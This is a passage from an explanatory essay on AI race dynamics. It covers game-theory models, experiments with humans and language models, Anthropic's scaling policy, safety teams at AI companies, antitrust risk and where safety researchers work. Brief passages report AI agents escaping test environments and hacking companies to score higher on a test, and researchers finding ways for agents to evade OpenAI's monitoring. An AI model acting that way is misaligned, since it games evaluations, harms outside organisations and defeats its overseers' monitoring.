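| Unsafe neighbour with 4 links | 228 | 57 |

The neighbour earns more than twice as much per race, but it copies the hub because the hub runs ten times as many races and so earns more in total. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each company's earnings by its number of links, the benefit of scale-free networks nearly vanished. Masuda found that this benefit also shrinks in general models of cooperation when each tie reduces a player's payoff.

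The populations are also much larger than the frontier AI industry, with 1,000 companies in the scale-free networks, 1,024 in the grids and 100 in the well-mixed populations. If five frontier companies all compete with one another, none of them is a hub, so a well-mixed population is the closer comparison. Making 10% of the companies in that population permanently safe had very little effect on the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that permanently safe companies would matter more if earnings had a weaker influence on whom others copied, as in Masuda's model of zealots.

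In a wider network, a company that sells computing power and also competes in many markets could still be a hub. It might have far more links than a specialist start-up, and its practices might spread for that reason. But the model requires such a hub to stay safe even when this is unprofitable. When Cimpeanu and colleagues gave some permanently safe hubs enormous funding and sped up others in short races, safety improved only slightly.

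A permanently safe hub can also do harm by stifling innovation that carries little risk. In the long race, it led the population to choose safety even when the risk was only 0.1 and the companies would have earned more by moving faster. In short races with the same risk, innovation declined much more gradually as more hubs became safe.

### What people do in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a similar race. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round, so the average length was nine rounds.

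A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one player was safe and the other unsafe, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each. Winners then risked losing everything, with a probability equal to a fixed maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% multiplied by the share of their moves that had been unsafe.

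The table compares how often people chose unsafe moves from the second round on with what two players could expect if they always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Points each if both are always safe | Points each if both are always unsafe | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

At the highest risk, two safe players would earn almost nine times as much as two unsafe players, yet people still chose unsafe moves more than half the time. They had an incentive to, because in a nine-round race against a player who is always safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize at a risk of only 10% and raises expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

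Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's willingness to take risks in a separate gamble to predict their unsafe moves. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% version later.

The clearest other pattern in 2,888 decisions by 338 people was that people responded to their opponent's previous move. If the opponent had moved unsafely in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe move rose by roughly 80% (a coefficient of about 0.61). Someone who would otherwise have a 50% chance of moving unsafely would have about a 65% chance.

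This may partly reflect lasting differences between pairs, since players in a reckless pair often follow one unsafe move with another. When Fernández Domingos and Han let each pair have its own general level of unsafe play in the statistical model, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and was only marginally significant (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Its effect depended on what the players had just done. The coefficients in the fullest analysis imply these changes in the odds of an unsafe move for a player who is one step further behind:

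| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move |
|---|---|
| Both players safe | +34% |
| Player safe, opponent unsafe | +8% |
| Player unsafe, opponent safe | −16% |
| Both players unsafe | −19% |

The increase after two safe moves was only just significant (p = 0.048), and not significant without players' first moves. Simpler analyses that ignored the previous round's combination of moves showed no tendency for trailing players to be less safe. All these patterns came from exploratory analysis, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

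The rules also gave trailing players an unusual reason to make unsafe moves. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher earnings from unsafe moves without risking one. In a real AI race, a company in second place can also cause a disaster.

A safe developer that trails a careless one is in the position in the second row. It falls half a step further behind in every round, but the table suggests that the gap itself adds little pressure and that the rival's unsafe moves matter more. If people tend to match what their rivals do, a safe developer will find it hard to stay safe, but its own safe moves may also make its rival less likely to cut corners. It would lose that influence if it abandoned its precautions when it fell behind.

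Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the experiment. To the three strategies in the original model, they added a fourth that starts unsafe and then copies its rival. With fairly strong selection, the model predicted unsafe play in 99%, 98% and 2% of moves at the three levels of risk, but participants played unsafe in 64%, 56% and 56%. The model came close to the data only when earnings had little influence on imitation and players often changed strategy at random. Participants responded much less to the incentives than players in the standard race model do.

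### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models, most of them small, low-cost versions. Each model supplied the moves for 60 players, and the researchers compared these players with 340 human players over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
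| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while most of the models used only a few. Almost every GPT-5-nano player followed one of three mostly safe patterns.

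An opponent's last move best predicted what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano did. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano moved unsafely 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the researchers told it to act as an executive who likes taking risks, it moved unsafely 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

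The reversal may have a mechanical explanation. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who make many of them tend to end up in the lead. Leaders can therefore show more unsafe moves than followers even if being ahead doesn't make players reckless. The same problem makes the human data harder to interpret.

Instructions had a much larger effect than position. Replacing the most cautious description of the executive with the most daring one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The safety of an AI agent that makes development decisions for a company might therefore depend largely on its instructions.

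The models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Showing it the consequences of each move for the current round raised its unsafe play from 52% to 61%. Results like these make language models a poor substitute for people in studies of how companies might behave.

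### When companies can slow down together

The models above treat disaster mainly as a private loss. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that a disaster would permanently end the profits of both companies in a race. Each company can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a steady rate, g, which is slower than racing. A disaster can happen at any moment while the more advanced company is beyond the limit that safety has reached, but not otherwise.

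A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than keeping pace with safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. If both companies race, the extra progress raises each one's profits at a rate of (1 − g)(α − β). But a company that paces while its rival races anyway gives up (1 − g)α. Comparing these two amounts with the rate of disaster while racing gives three cases. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they are:

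| Disaster rate while racing | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both race or both pace |
| Above 1 | Both pace |

In the middle row, the companies are in something like a stag hunt, where each wants to pace only if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a disaster rate of 0.9, in which the leader slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. Even with a loss that small, a company that cares only about profit would refuse to slow down if it expected its rival to keep racing.

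A safety-minded company might accept such a loss, since it also cares about harm to others. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies counted wider social losses. Above a disaster rate of 1, even a purely selfish leader gains by slowing down for a while against a rival that never does, because the period of safety is worth more than the ground it loses.

A safety-minded company has much less influence in second place. The danger in this model depends only on the more advanced company, so a follower doesn't directly reduce it by slowing down. Slowing down also makes the leader less willing to wait, because the follower takes longer to catch up. When both companies follow the pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up and only then slows down. This supports a careful company keeping up with the frontier, but only if the leader is willing to wait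 and the follower does slow down once it catches up. The model also ignores any danger from the follower's own technology.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies have less to gain from racing when the safe pace is already fast. Suppose the disaster rate is 0.45 whenever capabilities exceed the safe limit. With g = 0.5, both companies race. If g rises to 0.8, the boundaries in the table fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing becomes the stable outcome.

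Spillover from safety research therefore has a benefit that the models of cooperation left out. A published technique that raises the safe pace for everyone can give a selfish rival a reason to stop racing. But Fudenberg and Koh treat safety progress as given, so their model does not explain who would pay for it.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, companies see a rival's new capabilities only after a delay. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, a company that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in companies could shorten the delay. Their model assumes that a hidden system poses no danger until the company deploys it, so the model may understate the value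 of early disclosure.

*Racing to the precipice* reached the opposite conclusion, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another. The conclusions probably differ because of when teams can act on what they learn. If each team chooses its level of caution only once, information about its rivals mainly helps it judge how much risk it must take to win. But a team has less reason to speed up in secret if everyone can keep adjusting their speed, because it knows a rival will notice and respond.

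## What has happened to AI companies and teams that put safety first?

In the race models, a careful company can influence its rivals if it keeps up with them and stays careful. Several AI companies and teams have tried to do this. They have done much better at surviving than at keeping promises that became expensive.

### Anthropic's rise

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five colleagues in 2021. Martin Cid Magazine's *Anthropic files to go public* describes Anthropic's identity as the company that would slow down where rivals sped up. Time reported in 2024 that Anthropic had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. The race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic gave up a possible head start by not releasing Claude until the following March.

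Anthropic's revenue has since grown to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

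A company can therefore pay for some safety work and still become an industry leader, though this doesn't show that the safety work helped. Much of Anthropic's growth came from programmers who use its coding tools, and they may care more about the quality of the code than about the risk of a disaster.

Anthropic has also suffered for some of its restrictions. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over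 AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company now warns investors that its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1% of the vote, so outside shareholders cannot easily force them to drop such restrictions. Like the zealots in Masuda's model, the founders can keep cooperating at a loss, but their majority doesn't oblige them to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

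### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes it possible to trace what happened to that commitment and others:

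| Version | Date | Main changes to the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the ban on training or deploying without adequate safeguards; allows six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
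| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the unconditional commitment to pause; adds regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect its mission, request outside reviews |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Guarantees fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

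Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put that standard into force. It argued that the employees who could steal a model were too few to affect the risk much.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for dropping the pause in February. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

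The company says it had put the policy's third level of safeguards in place at reasonable cost. It kept those safeguards but withdrew the promise that could have halted its work, before that promise forced it to stop while a careless rival continued.

The new policy contains two narrower promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it has a significant lead. If every rival at that level has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, when pausing would hurt a safety-minded company most. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the trust must approve.

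In game theory terms, Anthropic had promised to cooperate whatever others did and now promises to cooperate if they do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, defended the change. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but acknowledged that people could easily have thought it was binding. A critic replying to the post's LessWrong copy said employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was binding. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments.

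Both sides may be right about what happened, since a written policy can allow changes that employees do not expect. But recruits who took a job because of the promise, and rivals deciding whether to match it, now have less reason to rely on the next promise.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of speeding up the race. The critic on LessWrong believed the company had broken an earlier promise not to advance AI capabilities, though many employees disputed this. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's core business plan is to automate AI research, and that it expects to lose to rivals if that fails. Anthropic replies that responsible developers who stopped while others continued would lose their ability to do safety research. This may be true, but a company could use the same argument to justify almost any acceleration its rivals might also attempt.

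Being careful has not prevented accidents either. US congressman Gottheimer notes in a statement, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations.

### What rivals copied

OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic credits its example for both. The timing is consistent with this, but governments were also pressing companies to publish such policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish theirs before the AI summit it hosted in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

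California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish such frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers also calls for them. Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped shape these rules. If so, its example has had a more lasting effect than imitation alone would have, because rivals must now comply even if they see no advantage in it.

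Some companies also adopted filters like Anthropic's, which block help with biological weapons. These filters are a bigger commitment than a document, since they use computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists. But rivals might have built them anyway, because any AI company has a strong reason to avoid being linked to a biological attack. There is less evidence that customers drove these changes, and the Pentagon, a very large customer, wanted fewer restrictions.

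Rivals did not adopt an unconditional promise to pause. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some of its safeguards were recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only some companies used them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic moved closer to its rivals' position when it rewrote its policy in 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

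### OpenAI's safety teams

A safety team inside a company depends on managers for staff and computing power, so it can disappear while the company prospers. In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. That amount was fixed, so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI's total increased tenfold, the team would have 2% of it.

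In November 2023, Sutskever and three other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had lasted ten months. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the share of computing power it was promised. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research.

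Leike joined Anthropic that month to continue the same kind of research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment work, followed in August but left Anthropic about six months later. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell no products until it has built a safe superintelligent system. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, so it has survived without competing for customers. Other members of the team stayed at OpenAI.

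OpenAI has since closed two more teams, one that studied the world's readiness for advanced AI and another that promoted the company's mission, but it still does safety work. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR described how two outside researchers spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI did not monitor reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. The company says it now monitors all such training for its most capable models.

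OpenAI let outsiders publish embarrassing faults two years after it closed its best-known safety team. The number of teams with "safety" or "alignment" in their names is a poor measure of how careful a company is.

OpenAI has also paused model training at least once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test. Altman said this forced the company to pause training. The pause was costly, but OpenAI made it in response to a failure rather than as a precaution.

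### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind has been a more stable place for safety researchers to work. In August 2024, three of their leaders wrote that the company's group working on the safety of highly advanced AI had grown by 39% the previous year and by another 37% so far that year. Google's other businesses can fund this research, so the group does not have to bring in revenue.

That stability has come with limited independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that, after years of negotiation, Google had rejected DeepMind's attempt to gain more autonomy through a separate legal structure. Commercial pressure can also affect when companies publish safety information. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first report on the model's safety tests about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had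 made in Seoul, while Google said it had honoured them.

Elon Musk's company xAI is a useful comparison because its safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to a 2026 Washington Post report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI when it released the Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report. xAI published one the following month, and it has also published a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A rival can evidently publish such documents without employing many safety staff.

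xAI was able to raise money despite having few safety staff. SpaceX, which now owns it, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, the record until Anthropic's listing. SpaceX's shares fell sharply after a strong debut, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). But SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so its share price is weak evidence of whether investors punish careless AI development.

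### A statement across company lines

In July 2026, employees of rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for something that none of their employers would do alone. It had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, when it appeared on July 28. By August 2 it had 1,324, including Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, according to Willison (2026).

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow the automation of AI research if that became necessary. They did not call for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they disagreed among themselves. The statement shows that concern about the pace of AI extends beyond one careful company. But signing didn't slow the companies down or cost them money, so it is weak evidence that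 they would accept a slowdown.

### How competition law raises the price of cooperation

Companies that try to slow down together face a legal risk. On September 12, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI all publicly supported a slower pace of AI development. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by doing so (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

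The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies may behave alike if each decides independently, so the subscribers must show more than that the companies made similar statements. But courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it had good effects. If a court treated slowing AI development like limiting output, the companies might not be allowed to argue that the slowdown made people safer.

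Even when courts weigh an agreement's effects, they look mainly at competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was unreasonable. A company that defended a joint slowdown on safety grounds would have to explain why its case was different.

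Losing would be expensive. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each participant can be liable for the whole amount. The law also provides for fines and prison sentences. Even a company that expected to win might avoid talks with rivals because of the cost of a lawsuit.

Adding a legal cost to the stag hunt shows how this could undermine cooperation. If a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, each needs to be 75% sure that the other will join the stag hunt. If hunting together brings each an expected legal cost of 0.5, they earn 3.5 and need to be about 86% sure. If the legal cost reaches 1, joining is no better than hunting hare, even when the other is certain to join.

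The law also makes it harder for companies to build that confidence. Conditional cooperators need to tell each other what they will do and check that the other has done it, and plaintiffs could present such exchanges as evidence of an agreement. Anthropic's promise to match rivals' safeguards probably carries less legal risk because the company made it publicly and on its own, but a joint timetable for slowing down would be harder to defend.

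Involving governments can reduce the risk that AI companies violate competition law by coordinating on safety. US courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government to act, even if the result would limit competition, so the request in *Pacing the Frontier* carries much less legal risk than a private agreement. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several ways for developers to stop together when one of their models fails a safety test. Some versions rely on voluntary agreements, which could violate competition law, but in another the law requires companies to pause, so they would not need an agreement.

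Some politicians want companies to cooperate without waiting for such a law. Two weeks before the lawsuit, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), signed by the sponsors of three state AI safety laws, urged companies to coordinate the pace of development. But the statement cannot exempt companies from federal competition law. According to the Associated Press, Amodei asked the federal government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

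There is also a case for keeping the law strict. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies' profits. An exemption for all "safety" agreements could let those companies keep prices high or shut newcomers out. An exemption limited to sharing test results and responding to failed tests would be harder to abuse, but it would not cover a general slowdown.

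### What a handful of cases can show

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all survived while investors were putting large sums into AI. Since careful and careless companies both attracted money, their survival is weak evidence of whether safety helped or hurt them. Its effect might become clearer in a downturn, when a company has to choose between safety tests and its next product.

People also pay attention to Anthropic because it succeeded. If 20 groups had left larger companies to build AI more carefully and 18 had failed with little notice, a list of famous examples would include only the two successes. Even if someone picked three safety-minded companies at random and all three had survived, the true survival rate could be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level.

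Anthropic's growth shows that a company can make sacrifices for safety without failing, and the Superalignment team's short life shows that a public promise of resources does not guarantee a team's survival. Two cases are too few to establish how often either outcome occurs. None of these companies has announced a long pause and kept to it while a careless rival caught up, so their history does not show whether a company could survive one.

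## Should safety researchers gather in a few organisations?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether to gather at the most careful company, spread out among its rivals or stay outside the companies. The best choice depends partly on how their work reduces risk. A researcher who mainly publishes discoveries does the most good wherever the discoveries come fastest, because every company can use a published technique. But one who mainly improves how an employer builds and tests its models does the most good at a company that is dangerous but willing to listen.

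### How many there are and where they work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at 67 organisations in 2025. The table shows three leading AI companies, a British government institute and the evaluation group METR.

| Organisation | Estimated technical safety staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 |
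| Anthropic | 40 |
| METR | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 |
| OpenAI | 15 |

By this estimate, Anthropic employed 7% of the field but almost half of the technical safety staff at the three companies. The numbers are rough because they are based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published research and a final intuitive guess. One commenter put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40, and another inferred from past corrections that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher.

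A March 2026 count gives a different picture. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI had about 200 and xAI hardly any, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

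The two counts probably define safety work differently, since OpenAI's safety staff is unlikely to have grown from 15 to 200 in a year. Of the three companies, Anthropic has the largest group by the narrower count and OpenAI by the broader one. Anyone who says that too many safety researchers work at Anthropic therefore has to specify who counts as a safety researcher.

### The case for spreading out

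In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* (2024), safety researcher Mark Xu argued that too many people in the field were choosing Anthropic over Google DeepMind. Xu wrote that Google DeepMind could plausibly build "the smartest" models because it has many talented staff and owns a lot of computers. A company in that position needs a strong safety team, even if safety researchers would rather work elsewhere. Anthropic rented its computers, and Xu worried that a supplier such as Amazon might one day stop renting them out and compete with Anthropic.

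Xu also explained how safety researchers could end up in the wrong places without anyone making an obvious mistake. Anthropic has a stronger safety culture, so the average safety researcher is happier there, but the more pleasant job may not be the one where they would reduce risk most. Xu had heard secondhand that many recruits joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind.

Some replies supported Xu. One commenter thought people underrated Google DeepMind, which had done more public work on international coordination than Anthropic. Its head, Demis Hassabis, had backed an international AI project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. But the commenter admitted that Google controls the company, so Hassabis's opinions might not decide what it does.

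Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, lists other drawbacks of gathering at one company. Its staff may start to think alike and become reluctant to criticise their employer in public. The field also becomes exposed to "a particular point of failure", since one bad decision by Anthropic's leaders could waste much of the field's talent. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, took these drawbacks seriously and joined anyway. He thought his particular skills would be more useful there than elsewhere, and described himself as "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to the concentration of talent.

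### The case for gathering

A commenter on Xu's post gave three reasons why concentration might be good. There could be "compounding returns to having lots of really strong safety researchers in one spot", because they learn from one another and get better feedback. Anthropic probably also gave each safety researcher more computing power, though the commenter was not sure. And Anthropic might be far easier to influence, because Google DeepMind was so much larger and more bureaucratic.

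Xu had already conceded part of this, saying that safety work at Google DeepMind involves more office politics and may be less productive. He thought this would be decisive only if researchers have most of their impact through the research itself, which he considered possible but not very plausible. The commenter thought productivity probably was the main consideration.

Another commenter, Ray, had spent at least tens of hours trying to understand and influence the culture of both companies. Ray thought Google DeepMind could no longer be fixed, but Anthropic might become "the one actually good scaling lab" (a scaling lab is a company that builds ever larger models). Having at least one good scaling lab seemed valuable to Ray, who found it hard to say why.

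Carlsmith offers a possible explanation. A frontier AI company can do some things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example in how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of danger from its own models and supporting regulation that would bind it too. If one company does these things properly, governments and rivals can see that they are possible.

Some recent evidence for this view comes from a critic, Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning in 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits Anthropic with placing outside evaluators inside the company, delaying the start of its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and calls these meaningful sacrifices. Only a company's leaders can make such decisions, and they are probably more willing to do so when many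 of their staff care about safety.

But Ray did not think Anthropic was good enough yet. Ray wanted it to explain publicly why the danger is so hard to avoid, and to plan for circumstances in which it would call for a worldwide shutdown of 20 years or more. The disagreement continues, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's safety culture as relatively strong "but I think still inadequate".

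The argument that Anthropic is small enough to steer has also become weaker. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company now has more than 5,000 employees and has at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture, according to former employees and others familiar with it. Anthropic says it remains true to its original vision. A group of 100 safety researchers would make up 10% of a company of 1,000 people but only 2% of one with 5,000.

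### Weak links and layers of defence

According to one reply to Xu, the choice depends on whether safety at a company is "more of an O-ring process or a swiss-cheese process". The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his theory, one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others.

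If safety works like this, good research achieves less at a company with poor security or managers who ignore warnings. Suppose a strong team raises the chance that a company's technical safety work is good enough from 50% to 90%. The team raises the chance of a safe outcome by 36 percentage points at a company where everything else goes right 90% of the time, but by only 12 points at one where everything else goes right 30% of the time. Researchers would then do better to gather at companies that are otherwise sound.

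In the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, each layer of defence has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in every layer line up. If each layer independently catches 80% of problems, the first catches 80 out of 100, the second 16 more and the third only about three more. A company with hardly any defences would therefore gain far more from another layer than one that already has several, which is a reason to spread safety researchers across companies.

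O-ring reasoning can also favour spreading safety researchers across companies if a disaster at any company would harm everyone, because even a perfectly safe Anthropic would not protect the world from an unsafe rival. The least safe company then deserves the most attention, provided that safety researchers can improve it.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions. Two companies each have a 20% risk of causing a disaster, and 100 safety researchers can work at either. Every 25 researchers at a company halve its risk.

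If all 100 researchers join the same company, its risk falls to 1.25%, but the other company's stays at 20%. The chance of at least one disaster is then 21%. If they split evenly, each company's risk is 5% and the chance of at least one disaster is 9.75%.

Gathering looks better if only the leading company can cause a disaster and the researchers can guess which one it will be. If the company they choose has a 90% chance of leading, gathering there leaves an expected risk of 0.9 × 1.25% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 3.1%, compared with 5% for an even split. The table also includes a compromise between gathering and splitting evenly, and a case in which teams of fewer than 60 people achieve nothing.

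| Researchers at favoured company and rival | Both companies matter | Only the leader matters | Both matter, but teams under 60 achieve nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 21% | 3.1% | 21% |
| 90 and 10 | 16.6% | 3.0% | 21.3% |
| 50 and 50 | 9.75% | 5% | 36% |

When only the leader matters, gathering beats an even split if the favoured company has more than an 80% chance of leading. It is hard to be that confident about a race between several well-funded companies.

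Even at 90%, the first few researchers to leave for the rival reduce the total risk, because the favoured company can spare them and the rival has none. A researcher can therefore believe that gathering is better than an even split and still do more good by joining the less popular company.

A minimum useful team size reverses this advice, because ten researchers who move to the rival achieve nothing there and leave the favoured company slightly less safe. The case for gathering is then strongest while the field is small. With 120 researchers instead of 100, both teams could reach 60. If both companies matter, an even split would leave a risk of 7.4%, compared with 20.6% if all 120 gathered at one company.

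### Do strong colleagues make researchers more productive?

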